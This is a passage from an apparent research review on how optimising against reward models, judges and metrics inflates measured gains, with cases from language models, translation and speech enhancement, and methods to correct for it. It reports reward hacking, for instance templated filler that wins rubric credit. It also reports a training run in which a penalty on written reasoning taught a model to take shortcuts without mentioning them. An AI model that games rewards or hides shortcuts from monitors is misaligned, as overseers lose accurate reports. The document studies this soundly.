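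The results for flattery were different. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models gave about the same score whether or not the system adopted it, while the gold score was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower if it did. But training didn't make the systems more likely to go along with users. An error that a reward model doesn't penalize inflates the gain only if training makes the error more common, which is much more likely when the reward model gives it a higher score.

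In three series of larger public models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share of heavily formatted answers rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during preference training, then stayed flat in a final stage that rewarded checkable results. Wang and colleagues didn't measure inflation in those models, so this shows only that the same shift toward heavy formatting occurs at a larger scale.

### Kinship between a system and its reward model

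Reward models overrated answers from their own family by about 0.1 standard deviations compared with reward models from other families. This bias existed before any selection and barely changed as N rose to 256. It also didn't help the system exploit the reward model in reinforcement learning. At a KL divergence of 4, the average inflation shares for same-family and cross-family combinations differed by only 0.2 percentage points, with an interval from about −10 to +10. A fixed bias like this cancels in a before-and-after comparison, but not in a comparison between a Qwen system and a Llama system.

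This result doesn't conflict with the preference-leakage experiments, in which students had learned from answers written by the judge itself or a closely related model. Wang and colleagues' reward models had all learned from the same mixture of answers, so their result isolates the effect of shared pretraining. Their experiment also concerns the link between the system and the reward model, and provides little evidence about the link between the reward model and the evaluator, which matters most for contamination. Each reward model correlated almost equally with the two gold models, one of which came from a different family, but the gold models were too similar for much of a difference to appear.

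### How reliable the gold score is

The main weakness of the design is that the gold models labelled the reward models' training data, which makes the reward models imperfect copies of the gold models. If the gold models overrate a confident tone and the reward models learn to do the same, training will raise both scores and the increase will look like a real improvement. Figures such as 41% and 66% measure how far the reward models depart from the gold models, and exclude any error the reward models inherited.

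The 2022 experiment has the same limitation. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setting doesn't capture mismatches between the labels and what people want, such as when labellers choose answers that only appear good.

Using two gold models helps less than it seems to, because both belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. Their scores correlate at .925, but shared errors can also produce such close agreement. The gold scores are best treated as another measurement of quality rather than as its true value.

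Wang and colleagues checked the gold score against other models. The two Gemma judges agreed with it on 85% and 86% of a set of test pairs, and Claude Haiku 5.5 agreed on 87% of the pairs it could decide. The gold models agreed with each other on 91%. The gold score is therefore unlikely to be badly wrong on ordinary answers, but it could still be wrong on the unusual answers that optimisation produces.

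The runs with audits suggest that the gold models do miss some faults. At the end of training, the unaudited system and the one with targeted audits had the same average gold score, 1.67 standard deviations above the reference answers, but the Gemma judges gave the audited system a win rate 6.5 points higher. Gold scores were used in training the audited system, which should, if anything, have made its gold score too generous. Either the gold models missed some of the unaudited system's faults, and its 41% inflation estimate is too low, or the Gemma judges favored the audited system for other reasons. Blind human ratings of both systems' answers could help show which explanation is right.

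### When the reward is a rubric

Rubric-based rewards can fail in the same way as trained reward models. In *Rubric Dropout*, GPT-4o-mini graded a Qwen3-8B model's answers to medical questions against rubrics during training. To track the model's progress, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, grade its answers to 1,000 questions from HealthBench-Hard, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The questions and rubrics differed from those used in training, so GPT-4o-mini was the only part of the grading that stayed the same.

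Both judges' scores rose at first. Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72%. Sonnet's scores confirmed none of GPT-4o-mini's gain after step 240. The gap between them grew from 29 points to 44. A similar run on science questions ended worse, with Sonnet's score falling from 67.5% to about 46%.

Almost all of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes favoured the system. It often gave credit where Sonnet gave none, while the reverse happened on at most 3.1% of the criteria. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which can satisfy a criterion such as "well-organized" despite having little content. In the science run, every late answer also reached the length limit, so truncation may explain some of the collapse.

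The experiment is good evidence of when the two scores diverged. But Sonnet may be the stricter judge, so the size of the gap doesn't give an inflation share that can be compared with Wang and colleagues' figures.

The proposed remedy randomly leaves out some of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All answers to the same prompt are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their grades stay comparable. A template that satisfies one generic criterion then earns its reward only when that criterion is included. The table shows Sonnet's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

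| Criteria left out | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Leaving out half of the criteria mainly slowed the decline. The gap between the two judges late in training shrank from 37.2 to 29.5 points in science, but only from 40.3 to 38.4 in medicine, so GPT-4o-mini's score was still a poor measure of quality. Stopping training earlier would have helped more. In science, the best checkpoint trained on the full rubric scored 67.5%, ten points above the average late in training with half of the criteria left out. But a developer would need Sonnet's scores to find that checkpoint, so Sonnet could no longer serve as the final audit.

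These are single runs, and the best proportion to leave out varied with model size and subject. In medicine, leaving out 60% of the rubric made the late score slightly worse than using all of it. A different method, which gave extra weight to the criteria that best distinguished between answers, also did worse, with a late score of 27.0%. The researchers suspect it concentrated training on the criteria the system was learning to exploit.

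### When the right answers are known

The legal-reasoning study, *Better Call Reward*, used questions with known yes-or-no answers, so it didn't need a gold model. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with a formula that rewarded citations, legal terms and length but ignored correctness. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50.0%, no better than guessing, to 7.2%.

Nearly all of this apparent collapse in legal reasoning comes from missing answers. The model was supposed to finish with a line stating its answer, which it did 90.0% of the time before training and 10.9% afterwards. The formula kept rewarding length up to about 308 words, more than would fit within the 256-token limit, so many answers were probably cut off before the final line. The study can't distinguish this from the model having learned not to commit to an answer, but testing the trained model with a higher limit would.

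When the trained model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training. The 65.7% is based on only about 35 answers, and in a smaller test set accuracy on answered questions fell from 54% to 20%, or one correct answer out of five. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the model's reasoning improved or got worse.

Results measured against an answer key still depend on the scoring rule. Accuracy counts a missing answer as wrong. During training, the researchers also logged a score that gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. This is the score that stayed near zero in the training curves discussed earlier. The published test results imply that it averaged 0.10 before training (50% right minus 40% wrong) and about 0.04 afterwards. Performance therefore collapsed when measured by accuracy but barely changed on this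 score, which does not count missing answers as wrong.

The researchers designed a warning measure to detect answers that looked authoritative regardless of whether they were right, but they built it from the same features as the reward, and in practice it mostly measured length. After training, almost every answer scored close to the maximum, so the measure could no longer separate good answers from bad ones. The study involved one training run with a deliberately bad reward, so it provides little evidence about how much inflation to expect from a reward model that partly tracks quality.

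### A gain that an outside judge confirmed

Some gains remain when an outside judge grades them. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) automatically rewrote the two system prompts of a research agent built on GPT-5.4. Smaller GPT models judged whether the agent's sources were relevant and supported its claims, and a wrong final answer received no reward.

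The best new prompts raised the average reward by 0.202 on the 24 tasks used to select them, but by only 0.079 on 500 tasks about other topics. The same judges graded both sets, so a change of judge can't explain the difference. Lumer and colleagues attribute it to choosing the best of seven candidates on a few tasks with noisy judges, the winner's-score problem described earlier. They had suspected memorisation, because nearly half of the winning text consisted of training questions with their answers, but the gain on those questions was only 0.090, about the same as on new topics.

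To check whether the judges favoured an agent from their own family, the researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to grade 12 of the new tasks. The gain was 0.129 under Claude and 0.069 under the GPT judges. With Claude's grades as the audit, the inflation share is −87%, so the GPT judges understated the gain.

Twelve tasks are too few to give a precise figure, however. In the 500-task test, the change in reward had a standard deviation of about 0.32 across tasks, so an average over 12 tasks has a standard error of about 0.09. Neither gain is clearly different from zero. The difference between the two gains is more reliable than either gain because both judges graded the same answers, but the paper gives no confidence interval for it.

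Low inflation would also be unsurprising here, because the method tried seven versions of the prompts over 240 trial runs, which is much less optimization pressure than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning. *How2Everything* is stronger evidence that a gain can persist under a different judge, because outside judges confirmed most of its gain from reinforcement learning.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

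Safety monitoring can become contaminated too. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, where a model raises its score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. This measurement works only as long as developers don't train the written reasoning itself.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally reached the written reasoning. According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent over the run, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

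A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour was probably getting worse. By the measure used for other gains, the inflation share is above 100% because the audit result moved in the opposite direction.

Counting words also exaggerated how much open discussion had declined. If the solution features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts by the end for every 100 at the start. Openly discussed shortcuts would have fallen from about 89 to 80, or about 10%, while the words associated with them fell by 61%. Silent shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46. The model may have learned to avoid particular expressions more than it learned to hide what it was doing, though the solution features are only an indirect measure.

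Google compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty was computed without the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training in the second run, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall in the first. A developer therefore has to check the solutions to find out whether such a penalty reduces shortcuts, because the penalty changes what the reasoning reveals.

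## How large the inflation was in machine translation and speech enhancement

Most of the experiments with language models used a stronger model in place of human judgment. Machine translation and speech enhancement, which removes noise from speech recordings, allow a better check because researchers in both fields regularly ask people to rate the outputs. Both fields also have many automatic metrics that work in quite different ways, so researchers can see which metrics rise together when a developer optimises one of them.

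### Selecting translations with a metric

Translation metrics come in two main types. BLEU and chrF measure how many words or characters a translation shares with a reference translation written by a person. Neural metrics, such as COMET, BLEURT and MetricX, are models trained to predict human ratings. Some, including CometKiwi, don't need a reference.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding generates several candidate translations of a text and uses a metric to choose among them. The metric scores each candidate against all the others, treating each of them as a reference, and the system outputs the candidate with the highest average score. This is best-of-N with a scorer that rewards agreement with the rest of the pool. A candidate with an unusual mistake usually loses, unless the metric overlooks that kind of mistake.

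Pombal and colleagues tried this with Tower-v2, a 7-billion-parameter translation model, using pools of 20 candidates. Their baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word. The table shows some of their English-to-Chinese results.

| Metric used for selection | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy) | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
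| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 38.91 | 39.14 |

Selecting translations with COMET raised the COMET score by 1.16 points. Between two ordinary systems, a difference of that size would mean people prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time. But chrF fell by 3.48 points, BLEU fell by more, and BLEURT fell slightly.

chrF also penalises good translations that are worded differently from the reference, so the drop in chrF doesn't prove that the translations got worse. Some of the drop probably also comes from sampling the candidates at random, since a random sample may well score lower on chrF than the greedy translation. If selecting for COMET were the whole cause, a larger pool should have made the drop bigger. With 50 candidates, COMET rose further, to 88.72, but chrF fell only to 40.35.

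Comparing COMET with BLEURT avoids this problem because both were used to select from the same kind of pool. The next table shows each metric's gain over greedy decoding when COMET was used for selection and when BLEURT was.

| Language pair | COMET gain, COMET selects | COMET gain, BLEURT selects | BLEURT gain, BLEURT selects | BLEURT gain, COMET selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 1.16 | −0.16 | 1.44 | −0.34 |
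| English to German | 1.31 | 0.30 | 2.39 | 0.99 |
| German to English | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Chinese to English | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.15 |

In every row, a metric's gain was more than twice as large when that metric had selected the translations as when the other had. If COMET and BLEURT select about equally good translations, more than half of each metric's gain on its own selections is inflation. The smaller gains may also be inflated, because the two metrics were trained on similar data and may share errors.

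Language models used as judges had the same problem. When Pombal and colleagues selected Chinese-to-English translations with the judge Prometheus 2, the average Prometheus 2 score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. A second judge, InstructScore, scored the selected translations slightly higher than those from greedy decoding, so a developer who checked only InstructScore would have seen a small improvement.

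### Filtering training data with a metric

Metrics disagreed much less when they were used only to filter the training data. In the filtering experiment mentioned earlier, Pombal and colleagues trained one copy of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on each metric's top-scoring examples, and another on a random sample of the same size. For English to Chinese, filtering with CometKiwi improved scores on all nine metrics, including chrF, which rose from 24.36 to 26.57. Filtering with xCOMET or MetricX improved scores on eight of the nine.

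In that language pair, each of the three filters scored best on its own metric, and Pombal and colleagues conclude that interference makes it hard to tell which filter is best. The results are clearer for the other three pairs, where the CometKiwi-filtered model had the best score in 26 of 27 comparisons, including almost all of those that used the other filters' metrics. For German to English, filtering with MetricX even made MetricX's own reference-free error score worse (7.34, against 5.94 for random data). The filter's influence on the score was evidently too weak to hide the drop in quality.

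Filtering can do more harm than this. For English to German, filtering with xCOMET raised the reference-free xCOMET score from 61.23 to 63.00, while chrF fell from 50.75 to 39.61 and COMET from 69.34 to 65.46. A developer who reported only xCOMET would have presented a much worse system as an improvement. No people rated the filtered models' translations, but differences in wording alone are unlikely to explain both an 11-point drop in chrF and a drop in COMET.

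### How the distortion spreads to other metrics

Pombal and colleagues looked at individual English-to-Chinese translations to see whether selection distorts all of the scores or only some of them, which averages don't show. When they switched from the 7-billion-parameter model to one with 70 billion, both with greedy decoding, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of the translations. When they used COMET to select translations, the two metrics agreed for about 63% of them, but for about a third COMET rose while chrF fell. Where chrF stayed the same, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average.

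Selecting with BLEURT distorted COMET scores similarly but less strongly. Pombal and colleagues attribute this to the high correlation between the two metrics, which was .75 on the English-to-Chinese test set. But correlation on ordinary translations poorly predicts which metrics will rise together. COMET had a correlation of .67 with chrF and only .56 with CometKiwi, yet selecting with COMET lowered chrF and raised CometKiwi. As expected from the earlier statistical model, whether two metrics rise together depends on how much of their correlation comes from shared error.

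Human ratings show that selecting translations with a metric can produce real gains. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021), professional translators marked the errors in translations from several decoding methods. They rated MBR decoding with BLEURT above beam search, the usual method at the time, and the difference was statistically significant for English to German.

Later results were less favourable. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) tested selecting translations with a single metric, either by MBR or by picking the candidate with the best reference-free score. In four cases, covering Chinese to English, English to Swahili and English to Malayalam, people rated the selected translations significantly worse than greedy ones. Other neural metrics scored the same translations as significantly better, so evaluating with a different neural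 metric would have given the wrong answer. Results may have changed since 2021 because the baseline translations had improved, leaving less room for selection to make real improvements.

### Rankings that people reversed

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition in which annotators mark the errors in each system's translations and, for most language pairs, score each passage from 0 to 100. WMT also ranks the systems automatically. In 2024, Unbabel-Tower70B came first in the automatic ranking for all 11 language pairs. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that it was in the top group with human raters for only eight.

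It was still a very good system, and no other participant's entry did better overall. But English to Czech was the only pair in which people rated it higher on average than every other machine system. In English to Spanish, its average was 88.9, behind four other systems, the best of which scored 93.4.

Tower had used MBR decoding with COMET. The automatic ranking averaged two other metrics, MetricX and a version of CometKiwi, which the organisers had chosen for their different designs, but CometKiwi belongs to the COMET family. The organisers blame the mismatch on metric bias.

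Replacing COMET with another single metric wouldn't have helped. Pombal and colleagues measured how closely metrics matched human rankings of Tower against its competitors, on a scale where 1 is perfect. COMET scored .828, while CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX scored between .820 and .822. The metric least like them, chrF, scored only .596. It was more independent of the selection but too poor a measure of quality to use for the audit. This problem led them to develop MINTADJUST, a correction that combines several metrics.

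For 2025, WMT's organisers used a broader automatic ranking, with two language-model judges and three trained metrics. Even so, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warned that this ranking might favour systems that use metrics to select their outputs.

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the same reversal. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first in the automatic evaluation for every language pair but one, while human evaluators put Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group for 14 of the 16 pairs they rated. The table shows human scores for five pairs in which Shy-hunyuan-MT had ranked first in the automatic evaluation.

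| Language pair | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Best machine system |
|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| English to Czech | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| English to Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| English to Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers had trained it by reinforcement learning, with rewards from the largest version of xCOMET and from a language-model judge prompted with the GEMBA method. Three of the five scorers in the automatic ranking were closely related to these reward models. One was a smaller version of xCOMET, and the other two were GEMBA judges built on other language models. The organisers had added GEMBA partly to reduce the bias towards systems that use metrics for selection, but some participants were already using it as a reward model.

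The Egyptian Arabic result probably reflects criterion deficiency more than contamination. The organisers note that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, an error that metrics without information about the target language are likely to miss. People rated GPT-4.1 the best machine system, but nine of the other systems they rated had placed ahead of it in the automatic ranking.

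Errors in the automatic ranking also affected the human evaluation, because WMT used the ranking to decide which systems people would rate. For Egyptian Arabic, people did not rate 19 of the systems, some of which may have been better than those they did rate. Under WMT's rules for this year's competition (WMT, 2026), people rate nearly every system and the organisers release no preliminary automatic ranking.

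Human ratings also contain errors. When several annotators scored the same English-to-Chinese translations in 2025, the average correlation between two annotators was only .23. A 0.2-point difference between two systems, as in the first row of the table, therefore means little. But disagreement between annotators can't explain a 14-point gap when each system's score is an average of about 400 ratings.

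### A high score for unpleasant speech

The standard metric in speech enhancement is PESQ, which the International Telecommunication Union adopted in 2001 to assess telephone networks. It compares a processed recording with a clean one, using a simple model of human hearing, and predicts the rating from 1 to 5 that listeners would give. POLQA officially replaced it in 2011, but researchers still use PESQ to rank systems and often to train them.

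de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024), in *The PESQetarian*, showed how badly this can go wrong. They trained a network to raise PESQ and nothing else, and compared it with a network of the same design trained to match the clean recording's waveform. On a standard test set, noisy recordings scored 1.97 on PESQ, the waveform-trained network 2.78 and the PESQ-trained network 3.82, which would have counted as state of the art.

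Ten audio experts rated the PESQ-trained network's output below the noisy recordings it was supposed to improve. The network had added high-pitched artefacts to the speech. The POLQA score also fell, from 3.11 for the noisy recordings to 1.46 for the network's output. Since PESQ rose by 1.85 points and POLQA fell by 1.65, the inflation share was far above 100%.

A second network, trained to raise PESQ while making the signal as distorted as possible, learned an even simpler trick, which was to put a very loud click at the start of each recording. PESQ adjusts for loudness before it compares two recordings, and the click distorts that adjustment so much that PESQ greatly underestimates the noise. The click itself does not lower the score because the next step of the calculation multiplies the first sample by zero.

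The researchers then added such a click to the noisy recordings without cleaning them. The average PESQ score rose from 1.97 to 3.46, enough for fourth place on a public leaderboard at the time. They found a change to the loudness calculation that stops the click from inflating scores and barely alters ordinary ones. Other flaws remained, including those the first network had exploited.

### PESQ as one goal among several

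Developers rarely train on PESQ alone. They usually add it to a loss, the quantity that training reduces, alongside terms that keep the output close to the clean recording. In *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?*, de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2026) tested whether those terms are enough to prevent the inflation. They compared three versions of SB-SGMSE+ that gave PESQ different weights in the loss. The results are for recordings similar to the training data, and higher is better throughout.

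| Measure | No PESQ term | Moderate weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| PESQ | 2.91 | 3.56 | 3.73 |
| CSIG | 4.03 | 4.63 | 4.69 |
| CBAK | 3.64 | 3.79 | 3.73 |
| COVL | 3.53 | 4.21 | 4.33 |
| Segmental signal-to-noise ratio (dB) | 10.18 | 7.59 | 5.53 |
| ESTOI (intelligibility) | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| SI-SDR (freedom from distortion, dB) | 19.43 | 13.21 | 7.70 |
| POLQA | 4.32 | 4.40 | 4.22 |
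| DistillMOS (predicted listener rating) | 3.90 | 3.78 | 3.73 |
| Words recognised correctly by software | 93.7% | 93.5% | 92.7% |

The high weight raised PESQ by 0.82 points and the three composite metrics below it in the table by smaller amounts. The other metrics stayed about the same or got worse.

Twelve audio experts then compared pairs of recordings without knowing which version had produced each one. A statistical model of their choices gave the version without PESQ a strength of .534, the moderate version .371 and the high-weight version .095. In this model, the chance that one version beats another is its strength divided by the sum of the two, so listeners would choose the version without PESQ over the moderate one about 59% of the time and over the high-weight one about 85%.

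On a second, harder set of recordings unlike the training data, the moderate weight raised PESQ by 0.41 points and POLQA by 0.15. With POLQA as the audit instrument, the inflation share is 63%. The true figure is probably higher, because POLQA works much like PESQ and may share some of its errors. With the high weight, PESQ rose by 0.47 but POLQA fell by 0.21.

A second system, SEMamba, had a different fault. Its loss included PESQ scores predicted by a separate network trained for that purpose. This raised PESQ slightly on familiar recordings, from 3.35 to 3.42, but lowered it on the harder set, from 2.21 to 2.16, probably because the predicting network had learned from too narrow a range of recordings. Testing on new recordings revealed this overfitting but not the inflation in SB-SGMSE+, whose PESQ gain carried over to the harder set even though listeners' preference for the version without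 PESQ became clearer there. Listeners also preferred SEMamba without the extra term.

### Six metrics, few independent checks

The high-weight version improved on four of the first six measures in the table, but this isn't strong evidence in its favor, because CSIG, CBAK and COVL all include PESQ and so aren't separate checks on it. These three are weighted sums designed to predict how listeners would rate the speech, the background noise and the overall quality. Many speech papers report the same six measures, usually with an older version of ESTOI.

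de Oliveira and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in each sum came from each component, using all the recordings in their 2026 study.

| Composite | PESQ | Second-largest component |
|---|---|---|
| CSIG | 59.2% | Log-likelihood ratio, 40.2% |
| CBAK | 69.0% | Segmental signal-to-noise ratio, 30.3% |
| COVL | 91.1% | Log-likelihood ratio, 8.6% |

COVL nearly duplicates PESQ, so its rise from 3.53 to 4.33 adds almost no information. CBAK also includes PESQ, and it rose slightly even though its other main component, the segmental signal-to-noise ratio, fell by almost half. This is the part-whole inflation that test developers correct for, and here the part, PESQ, makes up most of the whole.

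Only two of the six measures don't contain PESQ, and one of them, ESTOI, hardly varied between the versions. The segmental signal-to-noise ratio is therefore the only independent check likely to reveal a problem, but a reader who counts improved metrics would count it once and PESQ four times. It would be better to group the metrics by what they share and count each group once.

### What made the inflation larger or smaller

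In speech enhancement, the results depended heavily on how much weight PESQ had in the loss. A moderate weight raised PESQ by 0.65 points, and listeners liked the result almost as much as the version trained without PESQ. Doubling the weight added only 0.17 points, and listeners liked the speech much less. The PESQetarian, which was trained on PESQ alone, produced artefacts, but it was a different kind of network.

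Selecting from more candidates in translation didn't have this effect over the range that Pombal and colleagues tested. When they increased the pool from 20 to 50, COMET's gain grew from 1.16 to 1.50, but the other metrics also improved or fell less. MBR decoding, like other forms of best-of-N, can only choose among outputs the baseline already produces. Training can lead a model to produce new kinds of output, and a metric's developers are unlikely to have tested it on anything like a recording that opens with a deafening click.

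Inflation also went unnoticed for longer when the evaluator was related to the metric that produced the gain, as in both WMT reversals. Using more scorers in the 2025 ranking didn't prevent this, because most of them were related to metrics in the winning system's reward.

Combining metrics worked better at the selection stage. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, people rated translations selected with an ensemble of metrics above greedy translations, but they didn't rate those selected with a single metric above greedy ones. With an ensemble, a bad translation has to score well on most of the metrics to be selected. But every metric in the ensemble then influences the output, so the audit depends more on human raters.

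## Correcting a contaminated score

The home-insurance company's specialists confirmed 10 of the 16 points that Judge A reported. They graded answers to only 300 questions, while Judge A could grade thousands overnight, so publishing only the 10 would forgo the judge's larger sample. A good correction keeps that sample and removes the judge's error. Some methods attempt this without human grades, but they work much less well.

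### Calibrating the judge on human grades

The soundest method is prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, devised it for scientists who have many cheap predictions and few careful measurements, which is also the position of a developer with a language-model judge. The judge grades a large number of a system's outputs. People then grade a random sample of them without seeing the judge's grades, and the developer uses that sample to estimate how far off the judge is:

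corrected average = judge's average on all outputs − average of (judge's grade − human grade) on the rated sample

The developer does this separately for the baseline and the optimised system, then subtracts one corrected average from the other.

Suppose a judge that grades from 0 to 1 shows a gain of 0.30 for an optimised system over its baseline, and people grade 300 outputs from each. On average, the judge's grades are higher than the human grades by 0.02 for the baseline and 0.12 for the optimised system. The corrected gain is 0.30 − 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.20, a third less than the measured gain.

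If the differences between human and judge grades have a standard deviation of 0.4 in both systems, the standard error of the corrected gain is 0.4 × √(1/300 + 1/300), or about 0.033. The 95% interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.26. Both figures leave out the sampling error in the judge's own averages, which is small if the judge graded many thousands of outputs.

The judge's grades narrow the interval. If the human grades have a standard deviation of 0.5, the 600 human grades alone would give an interval of 0.08 either way instead of 0.064, and matching the narrower interval would take about 470 human grades per system. But if the judge grades only the same 300 outputs as the people, its grades cancel out of the formula and leave the human average, with its wider interval. This is the case for the home-insurance company, so its corrected gain would be exactly the specialists' 10 points until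 Judge A grades more answers.

The method's validity depends entirely on the human grades. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that a poor predictor widens the interval but does not make it wrong, provided the predictor was trained on different data. Otherwise its errors look too small and the interval is too narrow. A developer who has used 300 human ratings to tune the judge's prompt therefore needs new ratings for the correction. The raters must also be independent of the reward model, since the method treats any error they share with it as true quality.

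A refinement called *PPI++* (2023) multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight calculated from the data. The weight approaches zero when the judge's grades are uninformative, so the resulting estimate is essentially never less precise than one based on the human grades alone.

A small pilot can show how many ratings the correction needs. For pass-or-fail grades, the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) implies that the correction's noise depends on how often the judge and human raters disagree. If they disagree on 20% of outputs and the judge's pass rate is 10 percentage points too high, the standard deviation of the differences is √(0.20 − 0.10²), or 0.44. With a standard deviation of 0.4, detecting a real gain of 0.10 four times out of five takes about 250 ratings per system, and a gain of 0.05 takes about 1,000. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered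 Inference* (2026) derives formulas for planning sample sizes and warns that counting predictions as real labels leads to studies that are too small.

The saving can be small when the systems being compared are similar. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared successive versions of coding agents, using software tests to check which solutions worked. With 80 labelled tasks, adding a judge narrowed the interval for the difference between versions by only 5%, about as much as labelling nine more tasks would have. Two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so there are few differences for the judge to help measure.

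### Why ratings of the baseline aren't enough

In the worked example, suppose people had rated only the baseline's outputs. The developer would have learned that the judge's scores for those outputs were 0.02 too high on average, subtracted 0.02 from both systems' averages and still reported a gain of 0.30. The gain is inflated entirely because the judge's error differs between the two systems, and ratings of the baseline alone don't measure that difference.

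A more sophisticated correction can make matters worse. For pass-or-fail grades, the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests, estimates the true pass rate as

(judge's pass rate − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

The true-pass rate is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and the false-pass rate is the share of bad outputs that it passes. Suppose these rates are 80% and 30% on the baseline's outputs, half of which are good. The judge passes 55% of the outputs. Training teaches the system to make bad outputs more convincing, without making more of them good, and the false-pass rate rises to 40%. The judge now passes 60%, a false gain of 5 points. Correcting both figures with the baseline's rates gives 50% and 60%, so the corrected gain is 10 points. The formula divides the 5-point error by 0.5, the difference between the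 baseline's two rates, which doubles it.

Li found that this happens in practice, even though nobody had trained the agents to score well with the judges. Across 20 pairs of agent versions, reusing the old version's error rates increased the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Some of that increase is noise, because the division also magnifies sampling error. But the judges also accepted a larger share of failed solutions from more capable agents, so their error rates did change between versions.

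The reused correction can even reverse a result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but a judge's raw grades put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33.0 points behind. PPI++ with separate labels for each model put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, which is the right direction but much too large a lead. The judge's true-pass and false-pass rates for Gemma were only 9 points apart, and no correction is reliable when a judge can barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

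Developers who want to collect fewer labels can at least test whether an old calibration still holds. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) fit a curve that converts the judge's score into an expected human grade. The curve can't fall as the judge's score rises, and it can account for answer length. The developer fits it on labelled baseline outputs, then labels 50 to 200 outputs from each new system and tests whether the curve's average error on them is zero. If the test fails, the developer refits the curve with the new labels or does not report an absolute score.

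Landesberg and Narayan tried this on about 5,000 prompts, with Llama 3.3 70B as the baseline. The curve also worked for a second run of the same model, a version with a different system prompt and a larger model. It failed for a system designed to be unhelpful, overestimating its quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Subtracting the 0.31 would correct the average, but they recommend reporting no score for such a system by default, because the curve may still be wrong for particular kinds of answer. For the systems that passed, 95% intervals from the corrected scores contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals from the judge's raw scores never did.

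The "true value" here is the average grade from GPT-5, and the judge, GPT-4.1 nano, is from the same company. Nobody had trained any of the systems against the judge. A deliberately unhelpful system is probably easier to catch than one that has learned what the judge overrates.

Passing the test is also weak evidence when the sample is small. In the worked example, a curve fitted to the baseline would still overrate the optimised system by 0.10. The test would miss this error more than half the time with 50 labels, but would catch it about 94% of the time with 200. Optimisation also raises scores above the range in which the developer has labels. The curve is flat beyond that range, so it can't distinguish between outputs there.

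Regularly re-grading an old set of labelled answers doesn't help correct a contaminated score. Li points out that this detects changes in the judge but doesn't show how the judge scores a new system's outputs.

### Predicting the contaminated metric from other metrics

MINTADJUST, a method Pombal and colleagues developed for machine translation, needs no human grades. It replaces the contaminated metric's score with a prediction of what that score would have been without the optimisation. Their main test applied it to the COMET scores of the Tower model that had used COMET to select its translations.

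The developer collects translations from a system that used no metric to select its outputs, and scores each one with COMET and several other metrics. The developer then trains a regression model to predict the COMET score from the other scores. Pombal and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees. The developer then scores the optimised system's translations with the other metrics and reports the predicted COMET scores in place of the real ones. If selection has raised the COMET score without raising the other metrics' scores, the predicted score stays low.

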